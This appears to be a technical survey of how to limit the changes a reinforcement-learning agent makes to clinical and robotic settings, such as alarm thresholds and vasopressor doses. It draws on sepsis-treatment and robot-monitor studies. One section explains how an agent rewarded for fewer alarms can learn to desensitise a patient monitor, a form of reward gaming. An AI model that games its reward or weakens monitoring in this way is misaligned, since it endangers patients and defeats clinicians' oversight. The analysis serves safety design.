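The total penalty for an error can depend on when it happens, even if the designer didn't intend this. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, the agent earns between 0 and 1 point for each five-minute step of a simulated day. If blood glucose falls below 40 mg/dL, the agent loses 15 points and the simulation ends. At the start of the day, the total loss can reach 303 points, because the agent also misses the 288 it could have earned. With an hour left, the loss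 is at most 27.

### The two errors of a change limit

A tight change limit delays a rescue, and a loose one allows a larger mistake. A simple model puts a price on each. Let $g$ be the gap that the setting must close in an emergency, $c_d$ the cost of each step of delay, and $c_w$ the cost per unit of a move in the wrong direction. Ignoring rounding, the rescue takes $g/\delta$ steps and a wrong move can be as large as δ, so the total cost is

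$$L(\delta) = \frac{c_d\,g}{\delta} + c_w\,\delta.$$

The cost is lowest where its slope, $-c_d g/\delta^2 + c_w$, is zero:

$$\delta^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_d\,g}{c_w}}.$$

With $c_d = 2$, $g = 4$ and $c_w = 8$, the best limit δ is 1 and the total penalty is 16. Halving or doubling the limit raises the penalty to 20, an increase of 25%. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the penalty weights. If the designer overestimates $c_w$ by a factor of four, the limit is half its best value.

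The model includes one wrong move for each rescue. If wrong moves are a hundred times as common, the second term is a hundred times as large and the best limit falls to 0.1. The model also applies the same penalty to every step of delay, although the harm may shrink as the setting gets closer to where it should be. If the harm in each step is proportional to the remaining gap, the delay term becomes roughly $c_d g^2/(2\delta)$, and the best limit grows in proportion to $g$ rather than to its square root.

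A penalty per step doesn't describe the harm correctly if the harm becomes irreversible after $n$ steps. In that case, δ must be at least $g/n$, even if the formula gives a smaller value. When the limits for increases and decreases differ, each direction needs its own calculation.

### When an alarm pays for itself

The value of an alarm depends on what anyone can still do when it sounds. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for monitors that watch simulated robot arms for signs of failure. Two neural-network policies made 1,562 attempts at object-handling tasks, 262 of which failed.

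During each attempt, they saved the full state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted from the saved points to compare letting the robot carry on with making it follow a fixed script: pause, put down anything it seemed to be holding, draw back and try again. They ran each response four times from a saved point, or sixteen times where the result was close, for a total of 128,340 restarts.

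In the main test of one policy, 66 attempts failed. In 14 of them, there was at least one saved point from which carrying on had, on a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. For the recovery script, the number was 33. But with a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the script did worse than carrying on.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also considered stopping the robot and starting again, and calculated the effect from the records. A correct alarm saves the rest of a doomed attempt, while a false one wastes a reset and a new attempt. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

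$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{F},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures the monitor catches, $S$ the saving from each one caught, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts.

For a monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, $p$ was 13.7% and $d$ was 87.9%. When it caught a failure, the alarm came at step 133 of 220 on average, saving 87 steps. The researchers weighted time so that a typical successful attempt counted as a tenth of a reset, which makes $S$ about 0.09 resets and $F$ about 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate was 1.01%, and the observed rate was 7.25%. With the other policy, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the observed rate was 7.04%. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold to aim for 5%, which would have been too high for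 both policies.

Even a detector that spotted every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. Failures were rare, and a false alarm lost roughly five or six times as much reward as stopping a failure at the first step would save. The real monitor's alarms came much later, so with the first policy a false alarm lost nearly 14 times as much reward as a correct one saved. Under the cost-ratio rule, that monitor should have stopped the robot only when failure was about 93% likely.

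The researchers also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost directly. Five of the eight combinations of monitor and response then gave no alarms on new data, and none had a reliably lower cost than never intervening. Alarms did better where failures were more common, and one type of monitor lowered the cost in a test where 34% of attempts failed. Using the alarm to start the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with a reset, but still no monitor was clearly worthwhile in the main tests.

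Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so missing one wasted time but broke nothing. The researchers also assumed the costs, but the monitor above still lost money when they varied the price of time tenfold. The stakes are very different for an alarm that monitors patients. Suppose one hour in 1,000 contains a real deterioration, the monitor catches 80% of them, and each correct warning does 50 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. The monitor then breaks even if it raises false alarms in about 4% of quiet hours, or roughly one a day. Frequent alarms would therefore be justified here, although the same formula favors silence for the robot.

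### How an agent learns to silence the alarm

Hospitals want fewer alarms, but an agent rewarded for each hour without one can earn that reward most easily by making the monitor less sensitive. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* estimated that raising blood-pressure alert limits by only 5 or 10 mmHg would cut the number of alerts by about half. The study predicted little clinical harm from changes of that size, but an agent rewarded for every avoided alert would have an incentive to keep raising the limits.

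A penalty for missed events may not stop the agent from lowering a threshold to reduce alarms. Suppose lowering an oxygen threshold from 90% to 85% avoids 0.3 alarms an hour, and a real event happens once every 500 hours. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for each alarm and 50 for each missed event. Over 500 hours, the lower threshold reduces the alarm penalty by 150. If it raises the chance of missing the event from 25% to 50%, the expected penalty for misses rises by only 12.5. The agent will lower the threshold, which is the correct choice under these penalties. If the clinicians object, the penalty for a miss was too low or the penalty for an alarm was too high.

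The agent can also mistakenly learn to stay silent, since it may train for months before it has missed enough events to learn from the penalties. Poor records make this worse, because the agent receives no penalty for a missed event that nobody notices. Staff who rely on the monitor are less likely to notice an event when the monitor is silent, so missed events need to be identified without relying on the alarms, such as by reviewing patients' charts later.

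Other systems have failed in similar ways. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) varied the penalty for flagging an honest edit. When this was more than 30 times the penalty for missing vandalism, the best threshold in the tests was 1, at which the detector could no longer tell vandalism from honest edits. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies language models that may decline to answer and lose points for wrong answers. In one simulation, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but training with the penalty achieved none of that policy's benefit. If a model declines every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so the rewards give no sign that answering would sometimes be better.

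A monitor can become less sensitive to failures even when it isn't rewarded for raising fewer alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold. When the monitor updated the threshold only after successful attempts, it flagged 94.1% of failures, with 8.2% false alarms. When it updated after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29.4% of failures. This is probably because failed attempts have high risk scores, so including them teaches the monitor to treat high scores as normal.

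Some bonuses for fewer alarms are harmless. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 proof that adding a bonus of the form $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to the reward never changes the best policy, where φ is any score for a state and $s'$ is the next state. If φ falls as the number of recent alarms rises, the agent earns a bonus when alarms become rarer and loses it when they become more frequent. A flat bonus for every hour without an alarm doesn't have this form, so it can change the best policy.

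### Whether a safety limit has a price

These failures are a reason to keep safety limits out of the reward. If the reward only penalizes large changes, the agent will make one whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty. Suppose an oximeter slips off a patient's finger and reads 60%, and the agent wrongly expects a gain of 100 from raising the threshold by 7 points. At 8 per point, the penalty is 56, so the agent makes the change. With a hard limit of 1 point, the threshold moves by only 1 point, however large the expected gain.

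*AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a related distinction between flawed rewards, which designers should revise, and missing constraints, which they should add. A hard limit supplies a missing constraint but can't repair a reward that favours silence. An agent with such a reward will still lower the threshold, in steps small enough for the limit to permit.

The objection is that a hard limit also implies a penalty for wrong moves, and it can harm patients by delaying a rescue. In the model above, a limit of δ is the best choice only if $c_w = c_d g/\delta^2$. With $c_d = 2$ and $g = 4$, a designer who sets δ at 1 acts as if a wrong move carries a penalty of 8 per point. Setting δ at 0.5 raises the implied penalty to 32. The choice of δ still implies this penalty when the limit is kept out of the reward, but the penalty is harder to see.

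A similar choice arises in statistics, where a designer can cap the rate of false alarms and catch as many events as the cap allows, or assign a weight to each kind of error and minimise the weighted total. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) notes that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The monitor warns when the readings are sufficiently more likely in a deteriorating patient than in a stable one, and the approaches differ only in how they set that threshold. They respond differently when conditions change. If a ward begins to admit sicker patients, a monitor with fixed weights warns more readily, while a monitor with a fixed cap keeps its old threshold and in effect gives each miss less weight.

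The objection is correct about the trade-off, but the oximeter example shows why it still matters who sets it. A designer can choose δ with time to consult clinicians and examine past emergencies. An agent that weighs each jump against a penalty relies on its own estimates, which are least reliable early in training and in unusual situations. The multiplier in *MedGym* falls between the two because people set the budget of 0.8, but the algorithm turns it into a penalty that the agent can weigh against reward at any single step.

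The case for a hard limit is weakest where delay causes sudden and irreversible harm, because the limit keeps even an agent that is certain and correct from acting in time. Letting staff make larger changes by hand covers some of these cases, if someone is there to do it. A record of these overrides also shows the designer when the limit was too tight and by how much.

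## Penalising large changes in the reward or the training loss

A penalty makes a large change costly without forbidding it. Let Δ be the change in the setting from one step to the next, and let λ be a weight that the designer chooses. Three forms are common:

$$\lambda|\Delta|, \qquad \lambda\Delta^2, \qquad \lambda\max(0,\,|\Delta|-\delta).$$

The absolute penalty charges the same for every point of change. The squared penalty charges more for each further point. The excess penalty charges nothing up to δ and λ for every point beyond it. For the oxygen alarm, with λ = 2, δ = 1 and no discounting, the charges are:

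| Change in the alarm threshold | Absolute | Squared | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 point | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 points | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 7 points | 14 | 98 | 12 |
| 1 point, seven times | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Under the absolute penalty, one jump of 7 points incurs the same total penalty as seven steps of 1 point, so an agent has little incentive to reach 92% gradually. The other two penalties are much smaller for gradual steps than for a single jump.

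Researchers use all three penalties. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), on robots that handle objects, subtracts the length of the vector of changes from the reward. For a single setting, this is the absolute penalty. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) squares the changes. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the excess penalty to numerical errors above a tolerance.

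Some designers reward small changes instead of penalising large ones. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a robot with legs and an arm that receives a bonus for each joint proportional to $\exp(-|\Delta|/\sigma)$, where Δ is the change and σ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. A change of 5σ already forfeits more than 99% of the bonus, and because the bonus never falls below zero, a change of 50σ forfeits less than 1% more. Such a bonus discourages everyday jerkiness but hardly distinguishes a large jump from an enormous one.

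### When a large jump earns more

Suppose the alarm agent expects to gain $g$ for each point by which it raises the threshold this hour. Under the absolute penalty it goes all the way if $g$ exceeds λ and otherwise stays put. Under the excess penalty it takes the first point free, and goes all the way if $g$ exceeds λ. Under the squared penalty it maximises $g\Delta - \lambda\Delta^2$, which gives

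$$\Delta^* = \frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

If λ = 2 and the agent expects to gain 20 per point, it jumps by 5 points. Raising λ to 10 would reduce the jump to 1 point, but if the agent later expected to gain 60 per point, it would jump by 3.

In theory, a designer can set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain by violating the limit. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.95, two returns can differ by at most 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. A fixed penalty of more than 40 for any change above δ then outweighs any possible gain, so the best policy never violates the limit. The penalty has to be fixed because a penalty of 40 per point of excess would be only 4 for a change that exceeds the limit by 0.1 points.

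However, an agent in training doesn't yet have the best policy, and it learns about the penalty by receiving it. Large penalties can also outweigh the reward for the task. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), this is why penalties on action changes tend to be small compared with the other rewards.

### Limits on the average

An average-cost constraint spares the designer the choice of λ. The designer instead chooses how much violation to allow, and the algorithm looks for a weight that achieves it. Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 when a change exceeds δ and 0 otherwise. Under the definition in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a limit $d$ on the long-run average means

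$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

If $d$ is 0.01, the agent may break the change limit once in every 100 steps on average. For an hourly alarm agent, that is about once every four days, and for a ward with twenty such agents, about five times a day. The constraint doesn't restrict the size or spacing of these jumps, so the agent may stay within the limit for 990 hours and then break it ten hours in a row. Using the excess as the cost takes size into account, but an allowed average of 0.01 points an hour still permits a 7-point jump, which exceeds the limit by 6 points, once every 600 hours.

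To find the weight, algorithms usually adjust a Lagrange multiplier, as in *MedGym*. *SHAPO* (2026) writes the combined objective as

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \beta\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected cost and β the limit. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, the algorithm improves the policy under the penalized reward and updates λ according to the violations. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses a rule that adds a multiple of each episode's excess cost to the multiplier and never lets it fall below zero.

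That analysis starts the multiplier λ at zero, so violations carry no penalty in the first episode. Suppose an alarm agent gains 20 from each jump and jumps in 5% of steps when the limit is 1%. If the algorithm adds 50 times the excess rate to λ after each episode, λ rises by 2 an episode. The agent has no reason to stop until λ reaches 20, which takes ten episodes. If each episode lasts 100 hours, it makes fifty forbidden jumps in that time. Once it stops, λ falls by 0.5 an episode, and the gain from jumping soon exceeds the penalty again.

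The critic also has to adjust whenever the multiplier changes, because the multiplier affects the reward the critic predicts. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes this difficulty and another one, which is that many algorithms limit the discounted cost, and this need not limit the long-run average. With γ = 0.95, a steady violation rate of 1% has a discounted total of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. An agent that keeps to the change limit for 100 hours and breaks it in every hour after that has a discounted total of only 0.12, so it satisfies a constraint of 0.2 although its long-run violation rate is 100%.

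Setting the allowed average to zero removes these loopholes in theory, but the multiplier can then never fall, because violations are never negative. The analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* also assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin, which is impossible here because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies limits on the peak cost instead of the expected total, which is closer to what a change limit requires.

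### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of a penalty on dose changes. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall so low that the patient needs a vasopressor to raise it. Vasopressors act quickly and a sudden increase can disturb the heart rhythm, so clinicians change the dose gradually. The researchers did not consider changes in intravenous fluids because fluids act over hours.

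They adapted a published agent and trained it on past decisions in MIMIC-III, a public database of American hospital records, with 20,938 patients for training and 2,160 for testing. At each step, the agent chose one of five vasopressor levels and one of five fluid levels. The vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The reward depended mainly on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, with smaller amounts for changes in organ failure and blood lactate.

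The largest possible change in one step was 0.786, from no vasopressor to the top level or back. Clinicians made such a change at least once in 57 test patients (2.6%), while the learned policy recommended one in 756 (35%). The policy also recommended a vasopressor 38% of the time, while clinicians gave one 15% of the time.

Jia and colleagues then added the latest change in dose to the state and changed the training loss to penalise the largest jumps. After retraining, the number of patients with a 0.786 jump fell by 77.5% to 170, or 7.87% of patients, which was still three times the clinicians' number. The modified policy recommended a vasopressor 24% of the time.

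To estimate how well each policy would do, the researchers fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment and calculated the expected discounted reward:

| Policy | Patients with a 0.786 jump | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned, without the changes | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Learned, with both changes | 170 (7.87%) | 8.07 |

On these estimates, the modified policy kept only about a quarter of the original policy's advantage over the clinicians (0.91 of 3.74 points). But the lost advantage may never have existed. Clinicians rarely made large jumps in dose, so the records contain few examples of what follows one, and the estimate for the original policy, which jumps often, is the least reliable of the three. The paper also gives no margins of error. No patient received the recommended doses, and each recommendation was for a patient state that the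 clinicians' doses had helped to produce, so the policy might jump more or less often if it were treating patients.

### What the loss formula charges for

The agent's network, with weights θ, estimates $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for each of the 25 possible actions, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. The loss that the network learns to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1\max(|Q(s,a;\theta)|-20,\,0) + \lambda_2\max(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\,0).$$

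The squared term is the temporal-difference error, and the $\lambda_1$ term penalises estimates beyond ±20. The $\lambda_2$ term is an excess penalty on $V_{\text{change}}$, the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one.

A limit of 0.75 penalises only jumps between no vasopressor and the top level. An agent could avoid the penalty by going from 0 to 0.04 and then to 0.786. The second change is 0.746, which is under the limit but larger than 0.5, a dose that the paper describes as high. The count of 170 patients leaves out jumps of 0.746 because they are under the limit, so it can't be used to check whether the agent replaced some of the largest jumps with slightly smaller ones.

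Using medians also makes the size of each change less precise. The top level covers doses from 0.45 to 1.005, so a recorded move from no drug to that level could be an increase of any size in that range, but the formula always counts it as 0.786.

A deeper problem is that the $\lambda_2$ term, taken literally, adds to the loss without affecting how the weights are updated. Training calculates how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The recommended dose belongs to the action with the highest value (the argmax), and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which action that is. Suppose the previous dose was 0, and the network gives the top dose a value of 5.0 and no vasopressor 4.8. If an update lowers 5.0 to 4.99, the recommendation is still the top dose and the penalty is still $0.036\lambda_2$. The gradient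 of the penalty is therefore zero except at exact ties, where it is undefined.

The paper's text describes the term as a penalty on the output Q-values, which would have a gradient, so the code may differ from the formula. The improvement may also come from the new state feature, which the researchers added at the same time. They report no test of either change alone.

A designer can avoid the problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward. This lowers $Q_{\text{target}}$ for a jump, and the squared term then teaches the network the lower value, though only from the few jumps in the records. Another option is to replace the argmax with a probability $p(a)$ for each action, which rises smoothly with its value:

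$$\lambda_2\sum_a p(a)\,\max(|d_a - d_{\text{prev}}|-0.75,\,0), \qquad p(a) \propto e^{Q(s,a;\theta)}.$$

Here $d_a$ is the vasopressor dose in action $a$ and $d_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous dose. If only the two actions in the example were available, the top dose would have a probability of 55%. Lowering that action's value from 5.0 to 4.6 would reduce the probability to 45% and shrink the penalty, so the network would have a gradient to learn from. A mask would forbid the jump and wouldn't need a gradient.

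### Later tests on sepsis

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), the journal version, keeps the limit of 0.75 and the argmax. It reports that 60 patients (3%) had the largest jump under clinicians, and gives the same counts as the earlier version for the two learned policies, 756 and 170. Its results table labels every change up to 0.75 "small-medium", including the jump from 0.04 to 0.786.

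The journal version adds an analysis of how a sudden dose change could reach a patient. A team of safety engineers, machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant listed nineteen possible causes, from a kinked line or a failed pump to a doctor who trusts the agent too readily. The penalty is one of several safeguards. In the proposed workflow, for example, the doctor suggests a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, and then decides.

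The team also required that sudden changes in the agent's recommendations "shall be close to clinician practice", but did not define "close" with a number. They judged that the modified policy met the requirement. Its rate of 8% is much closer to the clinicians' 3% than the original policy's 35% was, but it is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A hospital would need to decide beforehand which comparison matters.

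Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used penalties against dangerous doses, whatever the previous dose had been. They studied the AI Clinician, another agent that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, and defined four hazards:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
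- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and a low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much fluid

The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision in the training records, an amount they found by trial and error was needed to change the policy. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician chose 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. The retrained version made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians, but the original had already achieved more than half of that reduction without the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the original's hazardous choices by only about 6%.

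After retraining, the agent's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Some of the fall occurred because the new reward subtracts points for decisions that the old one did not penalise. The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, which Festor and colleagues suggest was to correct untreated low blood pressure. A low dose is also a small change for a patient who has been receiving none, but the study did not test dose changes, so it can't show whether large ones became rarer.

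According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers, Jia had identified a potential hazard in the AI Clinician, which had no hard-coded rule to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The penalties made such decisions rarer, but they are not a hard-coded rule against them.

A strict rule against all four decisions might itself cause harm. Clinicians may have accepted low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high pressure. The records don't always include these reasons. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan et al.), a later paper that uses the same database, applies a cost constraint based on physiological safety limits as well as a reward. It reports a 78% reduction in estimated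 mortality compared with clinicians' decisions, but this figure, too, is an estimate for treatment that no patient received.

### Smoother movements in robots

Robots make many more decisions than infusion pumps, and robotics researchers use penalties mainly to prevent rapid oscillation. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) argued in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* for putting the penalty in the policy's training objective instead of the reward. A penalty in the reward affects the policy indirectly, through a critic that may be wrong. A penalty on the difference between two actions depends only on the policy's own outputs, and when those outputs are continuous, its gradient can be applied directly to the policy network.

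Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the policy's objective:

$$J_\pi - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|.$$

The temporal term, weighted by $\lambda_T$, penalizes differences between actions in successive states. The spatial term, weighted by $\lambda_S$, penalizes differences between the actions chosen in a state and in a slightly altered copy of it, $\bar s_t$, so that sensor noise has less effect. On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier controller that relied on a carefully tuned reward. In simulation, it made actions smoother with all four algorithms on all four tasks. Rewards rose on a four-legged walker task but fell with three of the algorithms on a pendulum task, where smoother control reached the goal more slowly.

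Ahmed and colleagues tested penalties in the reward on the change itself, on the change in the change, and on the next difference after that, known as jerk:

$$\lambda\,\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|^2, \quad \lambda\,\|a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\|^2, \quad \lambda\,\|a_t-3a_{t-1}+3a_{t-2}-a_{t-3}\|^2.$$

The state also included the last three actions so that the agent could predict the penalty. On a simulated two-legged runner, the jerk penalty reduced the spread of jerk by 79% and the reward by 31%. The penalty on the change itself reduced the spread of jerk by 59% and the reward by 6%. In a simulation of a building's heating and ventilation, the smoother control reduced equipment switching by 60%.

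The paper concludes that the jerk penalty works best, but the comparison favours that penalty because it measures smoothness by jerk, the quantity being penalised. It also uses λ = 0.1 for all three penalties, which doesn't make them equally strong. One jump affects several successive differences, so the penalty for a single jump of size $d$ is $\lambda d^2$ when changes are penalised, $2\lambda d^2$ when second differences are penalised and $6\lambda d^2$ under the jerk penalty. Higher-order penalties are also less suitable for an alarm threshold because they apply only when a steady drift starts or stops. If the threshold falls by 1 point an hour, the total penalty is the same whether the drift lasts five hours or fifty.

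The state of the art has since moved back towards a simple penalty on successive actions. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the spatial term and steadily increase the weight of the temporal term from zero during training. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, their method, CATS, reduced a score for rapid oscillation by 63.2% on average. It did not reduce the return on any of the three walking and hopping tasks, while every other method they tested reduced it there at least once. They also note earlier findings that penalties in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

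Their proof shows why the spatial term may be unnecessary. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. The average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. Nearby states often share possible next states, so the policy also becomes less sensitive to small amounts of noise. The proof does not cover large errors, such as a reading of 60% from an oximeter that has slipped off a finger, because they produce a state far from the true one.

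Starting with a weak penalty and gradually increasing it helps the agent learn the task before it learns to be smooth. On the four-legged walker, one algorithm scored 4,251 with the gradual increase, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 3,656 with no penalty. However, the agent has almost no protection early in training, when its actions are most erratic. Ahn and colleagues accept this because they want only the final policy to be smooth.

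They also tested the policies on a real robot arm that had to reach a target and stay within 10 cm of it for a second. Every method always succeeded in simulation. On the real arm, the success rate over 36 targets was 8.3% without a smoothness penalty, 50.0% with CAPS and 72.2% with CATS. When the arm had to place a cube, the methods succeeded in 4, 6 and 5 of ten attempts respectively, and these differences are too small to interpret. The researchers scaled the position commands and used compliant motor control for every method so that they could run the unpenalized policy safely.

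### What penalties are good for

Penalties suit harms that build up over many changes, such as wear, heat and wasted energy. No single movement of a drone's motor matters much, so the designer wants smaller movements on average. Penalties also suit preferences with legitimate exceptions, as with the doses in the AI Clinician study, where the records don't always show whether a decision was sound or a mistake.

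A penalty can discourage changes that are within the hard limit but pointless. With δ = 1, the alarm agent may move the threshold between 90% and 91% every hour, which staff would find hard to follow. An absolute penalty of 0.4 per point adds up to 0.8 for each round trip, so the agent makes the trip only when it expects to gain more than that. A squared penalty with the same weight is the same for one-point moves but much weaker for smaller ones. For a round trip of 0.1 points each way, the absolute penalty totals 0.08 and the squared penalty totals 0.008, so an agent with the squared penalty may keep nudging the threshold for almost no benefit.

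## Clamping a proposed change before it is carried out

A clamp enforces the change limit in code, whatever the agent has learned. Let $u_t$ be the setting the agent proposes, $a_{t-1}$ the setting already in force, and $a_t$ the setting that the device will execute. The clamp works out the lowest and highest allowed values, $\ell_t$ and $h_t$, and then takes the allowed value nearest to the proposal:

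$$\ell_t = \max(a_{\min},\, a_{t-1}-\delta), \qquad h_t = \min(a_{\max},\, a_{t-1}+\delta), \qquad a_t = \min(\max(u_t,\, \ell_t),\, h_t).$$

With the oxygen alarm at 90% and δ at 1, a proposed 86% becomes 89%, a proposed 95% becomes 91%, and a proposed 90.4% stays as it is.

When the range limit and the change limit conflict, the order of the last two operations determines which one is enforced. For example, after a nurse sets the threshold to 94%, the formula above returns 92 for every proposal, which enforces the range limit. Using $\max(\min(u_t, h_t), \ell_t)$ instead returns 93, which enforces the change limit.

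Rounding can also break the limit. If the current setting is 90% and δ is 1.5, the clamp turns a proposed 86% into 88.5%, but a monitor that rounds down to whole percentages stores 88%, a change of 2 points. The clamp should come last and return only values that the monitor can store. It also needs to test for failed calculations, which many programming languages represent as NaN ("not a number"). Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so a clamp that checks only whether a value is too high or too low can let NaN through.

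### Limits that link several settings

When each setting has its own limits, the program can clamp the settings one at a time. The squared distance between two combinations of settings is a sum with one term per setting, so choosing the nearest allowed value for each setting also gives the nearest allowed combination. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a short function that limits how far a drone moves per step, and says that early prototypes often don't need a full optimisation solver.

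Clamping is harder when a limit applies to a combination of settings. Suppose two infusion pumps may each change by at most 1 unit an hour, and the two changes may total at most 1 because both drugs raise blood pressure. The agent proposes increases of 1.8 and 0.2. Clamping each pump separately gives 1 and 0.2, which exceeds the combined limit by 0.2. Taking half of the excess from each pump gives 0.9 and 0.1, which the limits allow, but the allowed pair nearest to the original proposal is 1 and 0.

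Finding the nearest allowed combination is called projection:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, \text{allowed set}} \|a - u_t\|^2.$$

Finding the allowed combination of changes nearest to the proposed one is a quadratic programme when the limits are linear, a standard problem for which solvers exist (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*). The designer also has to choose the units, because they affect which combination is nearest.

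The program must solve this problem at every step. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen warn that a device with little computing power may not be able to do this. They mention a simpler formula from earlier work, which assumes that only one limit is active at a time. In the pump example two are active, and applying the formula to the joint limit alone gives changes of 1.3 and −0.3. The change of 1.3 breaks the first pump's own limit.

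A solver can also fail to return an answer. Kasaura and colleagues reduced this risk by first squashing the proposals into a smaller range, but the designer still needs a fallback. If all the limits are on changes, the fallback can be to leave every setting as it is, which satisfies them.

### What the guarantee depends on

The clamp keeps each change within the limit only if the program has a correct record of the last executed setting, the first setting is sound, and nothing else can change the device.

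A common mistake is to store the proposed value instead of the executed one. Suppose the agent proposes 86%, the monitor executes 89%, and the program stores 86%. At the next step the clamp allows anything from 85% to 87%, so the threshold can drop from 89% to 85% in one hour.

Restarts cause similar errors. If the program restarts with a default threshold of 90% while the monitor's is 86%, a 1-point limit measured from 90% allows nothing below 89%, so any change moves the monitor's threshold by at least 3 points. The program should first read the threshold from the monitor, and make no change if it can't. It also needs the time of the last change. Otherwise, a program that crashes and restarts four times in an hour could move the threshold by 1 point after each restart.

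If a message is lost, the program can't tell which setting is in force. Suppose it sends 89% to a monitor at 90% and gets no reply. Either the command never arrived, or the monitor applied it and the reply was lost. If the program treats 89% as the current setting and next sends 88%, the threshold may fall by 2 points at once. If it treats 90% as current and sends 91%, the threshold may rise by 2. Sending 89% again is safe in both cases because the command specifies the setting itself. Repeating a command to go "down 1 point" could lower the threshold twice.

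Staff can change the setting after the program reads it but before the program sends a command. If the program reads 90%, a nurse then sets 86%, and the program sends 91%, the threshold jumps by 5 points. The monitor can prevent this by accepting a command only if its setting still matches the one the program read. The clamp would still let the agent start undoing the nurse's decision at the next step, by 1 point an hour, so a designer may want to suspend the agent for some time after a manual change.

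Two programs that each obey the limit can also break it together if both move the same threshold by 1 point in the same hour. One remedy for several of these problems is to put the clamp in the device, where every automatic command must pass through it.

With a change limit, any setting within the range limit is a safe starting point, because the agent can always leave it unchanged. Filters that protect a physical state need a more carefully chosen start. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) drew random starting states for a simulated drone until their filter could find a safe path from one.

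### Why learning can stall

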